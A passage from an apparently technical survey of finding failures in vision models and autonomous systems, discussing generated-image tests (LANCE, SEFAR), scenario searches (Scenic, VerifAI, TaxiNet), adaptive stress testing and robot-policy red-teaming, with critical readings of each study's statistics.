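2. Keep the images that the classifier gets badly wrong, meaning that none of its top three answers is the right class or a close relative.
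3. Group similar failures and have the captioning model describe them.
4. Add each description to the prompt, generate new images and measure the failure rate again.
5. Shorten the description and check that the effect remains.

These are the results for three classes, in per cent. The researchers chose the particular mistake for each class by hand.

| Class and mistake | Description found | All serious errors | This mistake |
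|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat as snow leopard | The background is green | 0.11 → 0.64 | 0.00022 → 0.0032 |
| Fly as bee | It is on a flower | 0.48 → 4.11 | 0.0014 → 0.72 |
| Crayfish as chain-link fence | It is in a net | 0.93 → 6.31 | 0.00047 → 1.73 |

Adding a flower to the prompt makes the classifier about 500 times as likely to mistake a generated fly for a bee. The ratio is so large mainly because the classifier almost never made this mistake with the plain prompt. For each prompt, the researchers generated images until they had 20 examples of the mistake, which took 9.1 million images for the plain Persian cat prompt. With only 20 examples per prompt, the ratio for flies could be between about 270 and 920.

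The generator's pictures were also much easier to classify than real ones. ResNet-50 made serious errors on 8% of ImageNet's test photographs of flies, compared with 0.48% of the generated flies. For Persian cats, the figures were 16% and 0.11%. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator produces more typical images. The failure rates on generated images therefore can't be used as estimates of the rates on photographs, although comparing the rates for two prompts may still be informative.

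The generator may sometimes draw a bee instead of a fly when the prompt mentions a flower. To check the results, the researchers used 30 web photographs per search, all showing the right animal. The number of flies mistaken for bees rose from zero to two, and the number of crayfish mistaken for fences rose from zero to four. Both changes are in the expected direction, but they are small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

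A larger check covered 36 further pairs of classes, with about 100 web images per prompt and five networks. In six pairs, the networks made the mistake on real images, and made it more often with the added description. For example, robins were mistaken for hummingbirds in 1.1% of ordinary photographs and 10.3% of photographs of robins in flight. The mistake never appeared in the other 30 pairs, which Wiles and colleagues attribute to having too few images.

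That can't explain all 30. On generated images, the classifier mistook a white, fluffy feather boa for a Maltese dog 42% of the time. Even at a rate of 5%, 100 matching photographs would almost certainly include at least one such mistake. Either the web search returned the wrong sort of picture, or the failure depended on how the generator draws feather boas.

The descriptions can also omit the cause of an error. When the classifier mistook a crayfish for a fence, the caption included the crayfish's colour and antennae but nothing that would explain the mistake. For Persian cats mistaken for snow leopards, the best description the automatic search found was of cats on a green background. The researchers found by hand that Persian cats walking in snow are mistaken for snow leopards five times as often as those.

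### Editing real photographs

Editing an existing photograph lets the tester compare a model's output on the edited picture with its output on the original. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) starts with an ImageNet photograph and an automatic caption. A language model changes one thing in the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the medium (such as from a photograph to a painting). The program then works backwards to find noise from which a diffusion model would reproduce the original photograph, and generates a new picture from that noise using the edited caption. In one example, the huskies pulling a sled become schnauzers, and ResNet-50 no longer recognises a dog sled.

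The study used 15 ImageNet classes whose photographs contain misleading context. It includes a valuable control, in which the program converts each photograph to noise and back without changing the caption. It also has a baseline that replaces a random word. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Network | Original | Reconstructed | Random edits | LANCE edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 74.0 |
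| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 81.9 | 79.0 |
| ConvNext | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 81.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 50.1 | 48.3 |

Accuracy barely changes on the reconstructed images, so reconstruction doesn't cause the errors. This comparison can't rule out flaws that only editing introduces, but the random edits partly control for them. LANCE doesn't use the tested network's answers to choose its edits, so it is closer to controlled variation than to a search.

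Fifteen people then judged 50 of the edited images, and on average considered the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If 5% of the edited images no longer showed the labelled object, and each network would otherwise have got its usual share of them right, this would account for about 4 of the 5.8 points of accuracy that ResNet-50 lost and all of ConvNext's 4.2-point drop. This is a worst case based on a small sample, but Prabhu and colleagues are too optimistic when they say that the problem is largely solved because editing errors are rare.

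### SEFAR: narrowing down the cause

*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) combines image edits with a search that gets more specific in each round. The tester supplies a network and a requirement, which consists of a precondition and the behaviour that should follow. One driving requirement is that the car must not accelerate if a vehicle is in front of it, in the same lane and within 10 metres. The tester also supplies images on which the network meets the requirement, and trees of features that shouldn't affect whether it does.

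In the driving example, the tree starts at "vehicle in front" and branches into type and colour. Type branches into truck, bus and sedan, of which a vehicle can be only one. Colour branches into black, green and blue. A blank entry at each level leaves room for features that nobody listed. The search then runs in rounds:

1. Choose the features to change, starting at the top of the trees.
2. Have an image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, change only the chosen feature and leave everything else alone. Repeat this several times for each image.
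3. Run the tested network and keep the images on which it breaks the requirement.
4. Show a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, each failing image beside its original and ask what changed. Ask about the features in the tree and about any other differences.
5. Group answers with similar meanings, such as "blue" and "dark blue", and use the most common groups to choose the next round's features.

In the first round, the editor replaced the vehicle in front. Some of the new vehicles made the network accelerate, and these differed from the originals in colour and type. The second round changed only the colour or only the type. The colour failures involved blue, green and teal, although teal was not in the original tree. Among the types, trucks produced the most failures. The last round tested specific features like these directly.

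The last round is essential, because a feature can be common among failures simply because the editor produces it often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the editor paints 700 vehicles blue and 100 green, and that the network fails on 10% of the blue ones and 40% of the green ones. The failures then include 70 blue vehicles and 40 green ones, so blue looks like the bigger problem until each colour is tested separately. In the study, one analysis found blue in 69% of the image pairs, but blue vehicles caused far fewer failures than green ones when tested on their own.

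### What SEFAR found

For each requirement, Mozumder and colleagues began with 100 images and made ten edits of each per feature. The driving network takes a camera image and outputs acceleration and steering. These are some of its failure rates:

| Requirement | Feature changed | Failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't accelerate towards a close vehicle | Vehicle is green | 39.7 |
| | Vehicle is blue | 11.3 |
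| | Vehicle is a truck | 10.5 |
| | Vehicle is a green truck | 25.5 |
| Don't steer left from the leftmost lane | Lighting | 29.1 |
| | Traffic-light pole | 26.7 |
| | Lighting and traffic-light pole | 51.3 |

Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combined changes make the network more vulnerable. The table gives only weak support for this. If lighting and the pole caused failures independently, changing both would produce

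$$1-(1-0.291)(1-0.267)\approx 48\%$$

failures, which is close to the observed 51.3%. A green truck is actually safer than a green vehicle in general. A combination can matter even without any special interaction, as in the earlier example of the dim profile, but this isn't evidence that the two changes amplify each other.

Replacing the whole background had a much larger effect. The network then steered left from the leftmost lane in 90.3% of the tests, even though the lane hadn't moved. More specific changes to natural or man-made parts of the background caused far fewer failures. The network may rely on several background features together. Another possible explanation is that a large edit changes the overall look of the image. The team had fine-tuned the image generators on pictures from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and the network learnt from CARLA too. A more photographic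 background may be enough to confuse the network, whatever the background contains.

A control like the one in LANCE would help separate these explanations. The tester would ask the editor to return the same picture, or to paint a black car black, and count how often the network fails. Mozumder and colleagues report no such control. Still, their results are somewhat reassuring. Background edits caused no failures for four of the seven driving requirements, so the editing itself doesn't always make the network fail.

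The reported failure rate of 16.3% covers all three datasets in the study, but it leaves out the background edits for these four requirements, along with other edits that caused no failures in the first round. Including them would lower the rate. The study also doesn't compare SEFAR with another method or with random choices from the same trees, so we don't know how much the round-by-round search helps. A fair baseline would make the same number of edits to randomly chosen features.

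The other datasets involve rovers. Adding a dust storm to photographs from Mars, in which the network has to detect big rocks, caused failures in 2.4% of tests. Strong winds and sun glare caused none. The dust storm is a good example of what an editor can add, since the existing photographs contained none.

### Did the edits preserve the precondition?

A failure counts only if the edited image still satisfies the precondition. If the editor moves the vehicle into another lane, for example, accelerating is no longer a failure. Mozumder and colleagues checked the precondition with separate classifiers for the driving images and one of the rovers, and with a vision-language model for Mars. On average, 93.4% of the edited images passed, with 91.3% passing for driving and 99.7% for Mars.

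The driving classifiers were only 94.5% accurate. If they made errors at the same rate on valid and invalid images, a pass rate of 91.3% would correspond to about 96% valid images. This assumes the classifiers are as accurate on edited images as on the images used to measure their accuracy.

Even so, the average covers all the edited images, and those the model gets wrong may be worse. SEFAR counts failures without first removing images that fail the check. This matters little for green vehicles, whose failure rate is nearly 40%, but more for blue vehicles and trucks, whose failure rates are not far above the 8.7% of driving images that failed the check.

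The lowest pass rate, 71.4%, came from changing the density of trees in scenes where the car has a green light and should accelerate. The researchers inspected examples and judged the classifiers wrong, because the road and surrounding objects hadn't changed. But they also mention that the green light isn't clearly visible in some of the original images. A classifier that keeps the car stopped in those scenes isn't obviously wrong, and the original images were poor starting points for the test.

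### How a search collects invalid images

Image editors often change more than the instruction asks for. In preliminary trials, Sorokin and Friedl used several, including NanoBanana and GPT-Image-1, to make their rendered car interiors look more like photographs. The editors sometimes moved the driver's arms or shifted the camera view from the front to the side. Sorokin and Friedl give no counts, but they judged the changes serious enough to leave the editors out of ISU-Test. If an arm moves, the driver may no longer be holding the phone, which would make the scene's recorded label false.

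Some of LANCE's edits made unintended changes. Changing "woman" to "lifeguard" also altered the person's apparent gender and made them muscular, and changing "people" to "athletes" altered their apparent race. If a network's answer changed after such an edit, nobody could tell which difference caused it. Other edits removed the labelled object. When a typewriter became a stapler, the image no longer contained the space bar that the label referred to.

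An overall error rate of a few per cent may seem tolerable, but a search for failures also collects broken labels, because the tested model will usually "fail" on them. Let $v$ be the share of images with a broken label and $r$ the failure rate on valid images. If every broken label counts as a failure, the share of reported failures that are false is

$$\frac{v}{v+(1-v)r}.$$

Suppose 2% of labels are wrong. If the model fails on 20% of valid images, about 9% of the reported failures are false. If it fails on only 2%, about half are false. The share of false failures therefore rises as the tested model improves.

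Wiles and colleagues checked 2,000 of their generator's images and found that 3.95% didn't show the requested class and 1.45% didn't show even a closely related one. In a separate experiment, they collected over 12,000 images that one ResNet misclassified, and a second ResNet trained from a different random start also misclassified 78% of them. They take this as evidence that the failures are general, and it may be. But every correct classifier would also be marked wrong on an image that lacks the requested object, so agreement between models can't show that the labels are sound.

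### Checking the images

The most reliable check is to have people look at the images. They need to review only the failures, which is much less work than reviewing every image. Reviewers should say what each image shows without seeing the model's answer. If several of them can't confirm the label, the tester should drop the case. Reviewers also need to see the original image to tell whether an edit changed anything else.

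Automatic filters are faster but less reliable, as Riccio and Tonella's comparison with human assessors showed. A filter that relies on a trained model may also fail on the same valid images as the tested model, and so remove real failures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 edited images no longer match their labels, and the tested model fails on all of those and on 40 valid images. A filter that removes 45 of the mismatched images leaves 45 failures, of which 40 are real. But if the filter can't recognise the object in 30 of those 40 valid images, it removes them too. The tester then sees only 15 failures and concludes that the model is quite robust.

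LANCE runs some of this risk, because it uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text, both to filter the edits and as one of the tested networks. The filter is likely to remove edits that CLIP can't recognise before CLIP is tested on them. Ramesh and colleagues avoided a similar problem in *CounterFace* by not using face-recognition models as checkers. In SEFAR, the editor and the model that names the changes both belong to the Qwen family, so they may misinterpret the same words in the same way. A checker from a different developer, trained on different data, would be safer, but many of these models are trained on similar web images. People still need to review a sample of the images that the filter rejects.

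Starting from a real photograph also gives the checker something to compare the edited image with. The unedited parts may still change, because the generator redraws the whole picture. A tester could measure how much changed outside the edited area and reject images where too much did. This would catch a moved arm, but it wouldn't work for changes of weather or lighting, which are supposed to affect the whole scene.

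### Choosing between an engine and a generator

| | Graphics engine | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Exact values, with everything else fixed | Approximate, and other details may change |
| Realism | Depends on the 3D models and lighting, and often looks artificial | Often close to a photograph, but favours typical scenes |
| Label certainty | Known from the settings, if the object is visible | Someone has to check that the object is still there |
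| Range | Any combination of the objects and settings that someone has built | Almost anything that people often photograph and describe |

A generator doesn't cover everything, despite what the last row might suggest. Wiles and colleagues point out that it might almost never draw a lawnmower falling from the sky, although ImageNet contains such a photograph. It can also draw things far more or less often than they really occur. About one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but 9 of 100 generated crayfish images contained a blue one. A failure rate over generated images therefore depends on what the generator draws and how often, as well as on the tested model.

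For the face-verification model, an engine is better for varying head angle and lamp brightness, where the tester wants to know the exact values at which the similarity drops below the cutoff. A generator makes it easier to try hats, hairstyles and busy backgrounds, provided people check that the face still belongs to the same person.

Testers can also combine the two, using a generator to find a possible cause that nobody had thought of and then an engine to test it under exact control. SEFAR's green vehicles would be a good candidate, because the driving network learnt from CARLA images. A tester could place the same vehicle at the same distance in CARLA, change only its paint, and see whether the network still accelerates towards it when it is green.

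## Searches over driving and robot scenarios

If a tester places a green vehicle in CARLA and the network accelerates toward it, every later image changes. Unlike in tests on single images, the tester can't prepare these images in advance, so the simulator has to produce them during the run.

The test case is therefore a scenario, which specifies where everything starts, how fast it moves, the weather, and how other drivers and pedestrians behave. The oracle checks the whole run, for example for whether the car hit anyone. The search space is also much larger. If a pedestrian can make one of three movements at each of 20 time steps, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences of movements, even with everything else held fixed.

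### One missed frame and ten in a row

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and its camera takes ten pictures a second, so it moves one metre between pictures. A pedestrian steps into the lane 12 metres ahead and stands still. The car starts braking when it first detects the pedestrian in a picture, and keeps braking. At a deceleration of 6.5 m/s², it needs 10² / (2 × 6.5), or 7.7 metres, to stop.

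| Pictures missed at the start | Distance left when braking begins | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 m | Stops 4.3 m short |
| 1 | 11 m | Stops 3.3 m short |
| 4 | 8 m | Stops 0.3 m short |
| 5 | 7 m | Hits the pedestrian at 3 m/s |
| 10 | 2 m | Hits the pedestrian at 8.6 m/s |

If the car instead detects the pedestrian in the first picture and misses the next ten, it doesn't crash, because it is already braking. Counting correct pictures would give this run the same score as the worst crash in the table.

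The tester also can't work out the crash rate from the average miss rate, because misses tend to come together. Consecutive pictures show the same pedestrian in the same coat and light, so a model that misses 10% of pictures will tend to miss ten in a row more often than the once in ten billion times expected if misses were independent.

### Describing scenarios and searching them

*Scenic* (Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language for describing a distribution of scenes. A Scenic program might place the tested car on the centreline of a lane and another car 5 to 8 metres behind a parked one. Each run samples exact positions from these ranges. Hard constraints must hold in every scene, and soft constraints hold with a given probability. Scenic can also sample a car's model or colour if the program doesn't specify them (*David vs. Goliath*, 2025).

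Later versions also describe behaviour over time. *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020) includes a program in which a car pulls into the tested car's lane once the gap between them falls below a set distance, which is also an interpretable parameter.

VerifAI, a toolkit from Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, searches such a space for violations of a formal requirement:

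1. A sampler picks a value for every parameter.
2. The simulator runs the whole scenario with the tested system in control.
3. A monitor scores the run against the requirement.
4. The program saves the parameters and the score in a table.
5. An active sampler, such as Bayesian optimisation, uses the scores to pick the next values. A passive one, such as random sampling, ignores them.

In one demonstration, a car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind some traffic cones. The search could change the objects' positions and orientations, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the tested car's speed and reaction time. It found that the neural network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. An image test could have found the missed cones, but only the full run showed that the controller didn't recover from the error.

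Dreossi and colleagues give no failure counts for that search. They do report 38 failures in 1,000 runs of a cart balancing a pole, but they describe the sampling as guided in the text and random in the figure's caption, so we can't tell from this count whether guidance helped.

### Scoring a run that doesn't fail

As with the face detectors, a pass-or-fail result would give a search little guidance. In the pedestrian example, the runs with no misses and with four misses both pass, but the car stops 4.3 metres from the pedestrian in the first and 0.3 metres away in the second. A search that minimises this distance ranks the second run as closer to a crash. Comparing distances across runs gives the search a direction, even without a gradient. Once the car hits the pedestrian, the distance is zero, as in both crashes in the table, so the search would need to use impact speed to find the more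 serious one.

Temporal logic extends this idea to requirements with several parts. It states what must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens, and a robustness score measures by how much a run meets the requirement. If an aircraft must always stay within 1.5 metres of a line, and $e_t$ is its distance from the line at time $t$, the robustness is

$$\rho=\min_t\,(1.5-e_t).$$

An aircraft that drifts at most 1.2 metres scores 0.3, and one that drifts 4 metres scores −2.5. A negative score means the run broke the requirement.

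Robustness scores can still mislead a search. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate the score. In one of their examples, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. At each moment, the score is the larger of the two margins. If the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically, the score is 2,500 (3,000 minus 500), and a small change in height doesn't affect it.

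### An aircraft that couldn't follow the runway

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) uses Scenic and VerifAI to test TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system. Its neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera on the wing, and a hand-written controller steers.

The scenarios had six parameters. The aircraft started up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline, up to 2,000 metres down the runway and up to 30 degrees off course. The time of day ranged from 6 am to 6 pm, and the clouds and rain varied. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the 30-second run ended.

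TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2% of over 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%, so finding failures didn't require a directed search. Plotting the scores against each parameter showed that TaxiNet did badly in the early morning and where another runway crossed its own. It also did badly on clear afternoons, which was surprising because the picture was bright. The researchers suspected the aircraft's shadow, and when they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

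They then retrained the network on new simulated images:

| Network | Met the requirement (%) | Left the runway (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2 | 9.1 |
| Retrained on random scenes | 82 | 3.9 |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83 | 0.6 |
| Retrained with extra scenes near the crossing and the runway's start | 86 | 0.5 |

The retrained networks learnt from the same kinds of scenes as those in the test, but the original network may not have. Some of the improvement may therefore come simply from a closer match between the training and test scenes.

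A later, directed search of the first retrained network used VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler, which repeatedly shifts its distribution towards the worst runs. After about 1,200 runs, the sampler put 79% of its probability on starts between 1,400 and 1,600 metres. This range correctly covers the crossing, which was already visible in the plots.

The failures were also less useful than ordinary images as additional training data. After further training with 20% more images, the first retrained network met the requirement in 85% of runs if the new images were ordinary, 82% if they came from the learned failure distribution, and 73% if they all showed the crossing.

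### Finding a crash, the likeliest crash or the crash rate

Random runs of TaxiNet found failures and gave an estimate of how often they happen under the assumed distribution. When failures are rare, finding a failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure need different methods. Corso and colleagues do all three for whole sequences of disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movement at every time step.

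Suppose one crash has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and 500 other crashes each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, for a total crash probability of 0.51%. Falsification could return any of the 501 crashes. Most-likely failure analysis returns the first, but preventing it would reduce the total by only about 2%.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to failure. At each time step, a reinforcement learning program chooses the disturbances, and its reward is the logarithm of their probability. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the most probable path has the highest total reward. A run that ends without a failure gets a large penalty. Ten disturbances with a probability of 0.9 each have a total log probability of about −1.1, compared with −4.6 for a single disturbance with a probability of 0.01, so the method ranks a failure caused by the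 ten common disturbances above one caused by the single rare disturbance.

Researchers developed the method for aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the method found several kinds of near mid-air collision in a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and that the results contributed to the case for certifying the system.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The search program controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's measurements. The tested driver was a set of rules, not a trained model, and it ignored anyone who wasn't yet in the road.

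The study compares deep reinforcement learning with tree search, which builds up a tree of possible disturbances. In all three scenarios, deep reinforcement learning found a more probable collision than tree search did. The paper also says that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% as many simulator steps, but its own figures give 43% for the second scenario. Those figures multiply the average steps for one tree search by 100, to represent the number of searches needed for confidence in the result. Without that multiplication, tree search reached a collision in the second scenario after about 18,500 steps, while deep reinforcement learning used 800,000.

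The meaning of "likely" also depends on the pedestrian model. Koren and colleagues assumed that people tend to keep the same walking speed and direction whatever the car does. Real pedestrians often stop or step back, so a collision that is likely in this simulator may be unlikely on a street.

### Estimating the accident rate on a motorway

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) estimated how often dangerous events happen by simulating six vehicles on about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California. One vehicle used one of two driving networks. The first relied mainly on lidar, a laser range sensor, and the second also used camera images.

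The other five imitated human drivers. The researchers trained several neural networks on recorded traffic and used the differences between them to build a distribution of driving styles. The search could change 404 numbers that set the driving style, as well as each vehicle's starting position, direction and speed. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision ever fell below a threshold.

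The study used the cross-entropy method to learn where dangerous runs were common, then weighted the results by importance sampling. In the learned distribution, other vehicles boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster. Sampling from this distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling, and up to 18 times as many for the camera-based network.

The gain in precision is much smaller, and the headline comparison leaves out the runs used to learn the sampling distribution. For the lidar network at the strictest threshold, 100,000 weighted runs gave a standard error of 8.9 per million, but learning the distribution had already taken 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have given a standard error of about 4.5 per million.

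The method did better on the camera-based network, where learning took only 20,000 runs. At the strictest threshold, plain sampling would have needed about 177,000 runs to match the precision the method reached with 70,000 runs in total. But at the loosest threshold, plain sampling was more precise than the method, even with fewer runs.

The driving networks are now old, but the statistical approach is still in use. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) and *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) continued this work. Dietrich and colleagues' 2026 bounds address the lack of a guarantee. Large numbers of parameters are still a problem, and O'Kelly's team had to restrict their search to keep the weights stable.

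### Searches against robot policies

Many of the newest studies test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. An error of a centimetre can make a grasp fail, so an object's position matters more for these models than for image classifiers.

*Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) searches for positions where an object irrelevant to the task makes the robot fail. It tests five models (π0, π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and VLA-Adapter) on two sets of simulated tasks. With the same search budget, its search method had an F1 score 0.268 higher than random sampling and 0.178 higher than an adaptive baseline.

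F1 combines the share of reported blind spots that are real with the share of real blind spots that the search found. If 10 of 100 positions are blind spots and a search reports 12 positions, 8 of them correctly, its F1 is 0.73. A gain of 0.268 is therefore substantial, but F1 does not measure how often the robots fail.

The evidence on lighting is mixed. *RoboLab* (2026), which varies conditions at random instead of running a directed search, reports success rates of 90 to 100% across changes in shadows, colour temperature and brightness (over a 500-fold range). Success depended much more on how close the robot's wrist camera was to its normal position.

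In *Where Success Breaks* (2026), by contrast, new lighting and backgrounds shifted the robot's approach enough to make it miss objects. The tasks and models differ, and the lighting and background changed together, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A tester could change only the lighting and measure how far the gripper ends up from its target. This would reveal a small shift even in tasks tolerant enough for the robot to still succeed.

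Other searches change the object itself. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) slightly deforms objects to make robots fail at grasping, insertion and opening drawers. A vision-language model suggests which parts to deform, and a gradient-free optimiser searches for shapes that cause failure. When people chose the parts by hand, the drawer-opening policy failed almost completely from the start, so the optimiser could add little. That policy receives the state of the scene instead of an image, so its failures don't come from vision.

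*ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its pick-and-place tests near the boundary between success and failure. Its eight parameters include friction from 0.05 to 1.2, mass from 0.05 to 2 kg, size from 2 to 12 cm, and up to five obstacles. It separates failures into missed grasps, lost grips, collisions and timeouts, and treats any collision as a safety violation. These categories are more useful than a single success rate because a slow robot and one that hits things need different fixes.

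Instructions can also be a search parameter. *RedVLA* (2026), which tests vision-language-action models through physical risks, cites earlier work on their sensitivity to wording. The tester has to check that a reworded instruction still describes the same task, because "by the sink" and "in the sink" are different places. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) uses quality-diversity search, which collects many different solutions instead of a single best one and so helps avoid near-duplicate failures.

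### When no driver could have avoided the crash

A search that rewards any failure will also find impossible tasks. At the extremes of *ROBOGATE*'s ranges, a robot might have to lift a 2 kg object with a friction coefficient of 0.05. Two fingers would each have to press with about 196 newtons to hold it, which is more than many small grippers can exert.

Searches over driving scenarios can also find failures that aren't the car's fault. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian in two of their three scenarios and the car in one. The search sometimes found solutions in which the pedestrian turned towards the car. Testers have several ways to exclude such cases.

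The simplest way to exclude crashes that aren't the tested car's fault is to restrict the scenarios. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) rules out head-on crashes and crashes in which another vehicle rear-ends the tested car. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) keeps only crash types in which the tested car is probably at fault. These rules also remove some real faults, such as a car that brakes hard for no reason and gets hit from behind.

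Another option is to check whether the car had room to avoid the collision. *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2019) excludes pedestrians who step out within 12 metres of a car travelling at about 20 mph. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) calls a collision avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the car had either 5 metres of space to the side or a clear road ahead for more than its stopping distance plus 1.5 metres. At 10 metres per second, the car would need more than 9.2 metres of clear road.

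The paper describes these thresholds as heuristic and the result as weak evidence. Under a literal reading of the rule, a crash could also count as avoidable when a pedestrian jumps out just in front of the car, because the road was clear a second earlier.

*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) checks visibility instead. It counts a collision as avoidable only if both the camera and the lidar detected the other road user in at least 90% of the last 60 frames. This rule is reasonable for testing how a car plans its route, but if the detections come from a vision model that is itself being tested, the rule could exclude the failures the test is meant to find. For example, a model that missed a pedestrian in ten of the last 60 frames would have detected them in only 83%, so the rule would exclude the crash.

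Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, build fault into the search. They use responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules that define a safe distance and what each party must do when the distance becomes unsafe. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed $v$, the safe distance is

$$d=v\tau+\tfrac12a\tau^2+\frac{(v+a\tau)^2}{2b},$$

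where $\tau$ is the response time, $a$ the highest permitted acceleration and $b$ the required braking. The search counts a collision only if the car broke the rules for more than a set share of the run.

In the original search, most collisions weren't the car's fault. In one, the car slowed down and a pedestrian walked into its side. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly in every collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor noise caused the car to fail to stop for a pedestrian directly in front of it.

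The verdict depends on the chosen response time. The study sets it to zero, which gives a safe distance of 7.3 metres at 10 metres per second. In the pedestrian example, a car that misses five pictures starts braking 7 metres away, which is too late. With a response time of half a second, the safe distance is 13.1 metres, but the car also has half a second to react, so the same braking would be acceptable. The rules also apply only once the situation is dangerous, so they don't penalise a driver for approaching a busy crossing too fast.

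A tester can also check whether an ideal driver could have avoided a generated accident. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that such a driver could have avoided more than 90% of its generated accidents by acting about two seconds before the collision. This check rules out accidents that were physically impossible to avoid, but a real driver might have had no reason to act so early.

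O'Kelly and colleagues rank accidents by probability instead of assigning fault. They argue that any definition of correct driving will have exceptions, such as running a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. This ranking works for estimating risk, but an engineer who wants to improve the car still needs to know which crashes it could have prevented.

The most direct way to check whether a trained model caused a larger system to fail is to replace the model's output with the correct answer and repeat the run. Fremont and colleagues did this with TaxiNet. They had chosen starting positions from which the aircraft could always reach the centreline in time, and every failure they retested disappeared when they gave the controller the true position and heading, so the network's errors had caused those failures. Corso and colleagues describe a related method that simulates each scenario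 with perfect perception and again with the worst possible perception. It is worth searching only the scenarios that are safe with perfect perception and unsafe with the worst, because the model's output determines whether the run is safe only in those scenarios.

Even this check can attribute a failure to the model when no model could have avoided it. *Where Success Breaks* traces some of its remaining failures to the robot's single camera, which can't resolve how far away an object is at certain positions. Those runs would succeed if the true distance were supplied, so the check would classify them as model errors. But the image never contained that distance, and the robot needs a second camera or a depth sensor.

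## Whether simulated failures occur in the real world

Rerunning a simulated crash with the correct answer in place of the model's output can show that the model caused the crash, but both runs take place in the simulator. To find out whether the model would make the same error in a real car, someone has to recreate the case in the real world and run the model on it.

### What transfer requires

Ruiz and colleagues state the requirement formally. Let $\tau$ be a mapping from simulator settings $\rho$ to the real conditions $\tau(\rho)$ that they stand for. The loss on a simulated input, $L_s$, should usually be close to the loss on a matching real one, $L_r$:

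$$P\big(|L_s-L_r|<\epsilon\big)>\theta,$$

where $\epsilon$ is small and $\theta$ is close to 1.

Yaw is easy to map to the real world, because 60 degrees in the simulator corresponds to 60 degrees in a photograph. Other conditions are harder to map. Ruiz and colleagues divide real conditions into known ones, such as camera pose, and unknown ones that nobody has listed or can control. A simulator setting leaves out the unknown conditions, so it corresponds to many photographs that differ in those conditions, and the model's loss will vary among them.

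A simulated input can fail while its real counterpart passes, even when their losses are close. Suppose the failure threshold is 0.702 and simulated and real losses differ by less than 0.05. A simulated loss of 0.71 is a failure, but the real loss could be 0.67, which passes. If the simulated loss were 0.80, the real input would also fail. The learned face search stops as soon as the loss exceeds the threshold, so it may return many borderline failures, which are the least likely to transfer. A tester could continue the search until the loss exceeds the threshold by at least $\epsilon$.

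The condition also has to hold in the part of the parameter space where the failures are. Even if losses match in 95% of the space, the other 5% could contain every failure the search finds. This is plausible because a search for high losses tends to find faces that the simulator renders badly as well as faces that are hard to recognise. Ruiz and colleagues call the condition a moderately strong assumption, and the yaw weaknesses they planted are only indirect evidence for it.

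### Why a bound on average risk isn't enough

A theorem by Ben-David and colleagues, which Ruiz and colleagues cite, limits how far the real error rate can exceed the simulated one. Let $p$ be the distribution of real images and $q$ the distribution of simulated ones. Let $g_p$ and $g_q$ be the functions that give the correct label in each, and let $R_p$ and $R_q$ be the model's error rates. Then

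$$R_p\le R_q+d_1(q,p)+\min\big\{\mathbb{E}_p|g_q-g_p|,\ \mathbb{E}_q|g_q-g_p|\big\}.$$

The last term measures how often the two labelling functions disagree about the same image, which should be rare. The middle term, $d_1$, is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ assign to the same set of images.

In practice $d_1$ is likely to be large. For example, if a plastic look appears in 95% of renders and 5% of photographs, $d_1$ is at least 1.8. The bound is then uninformative, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

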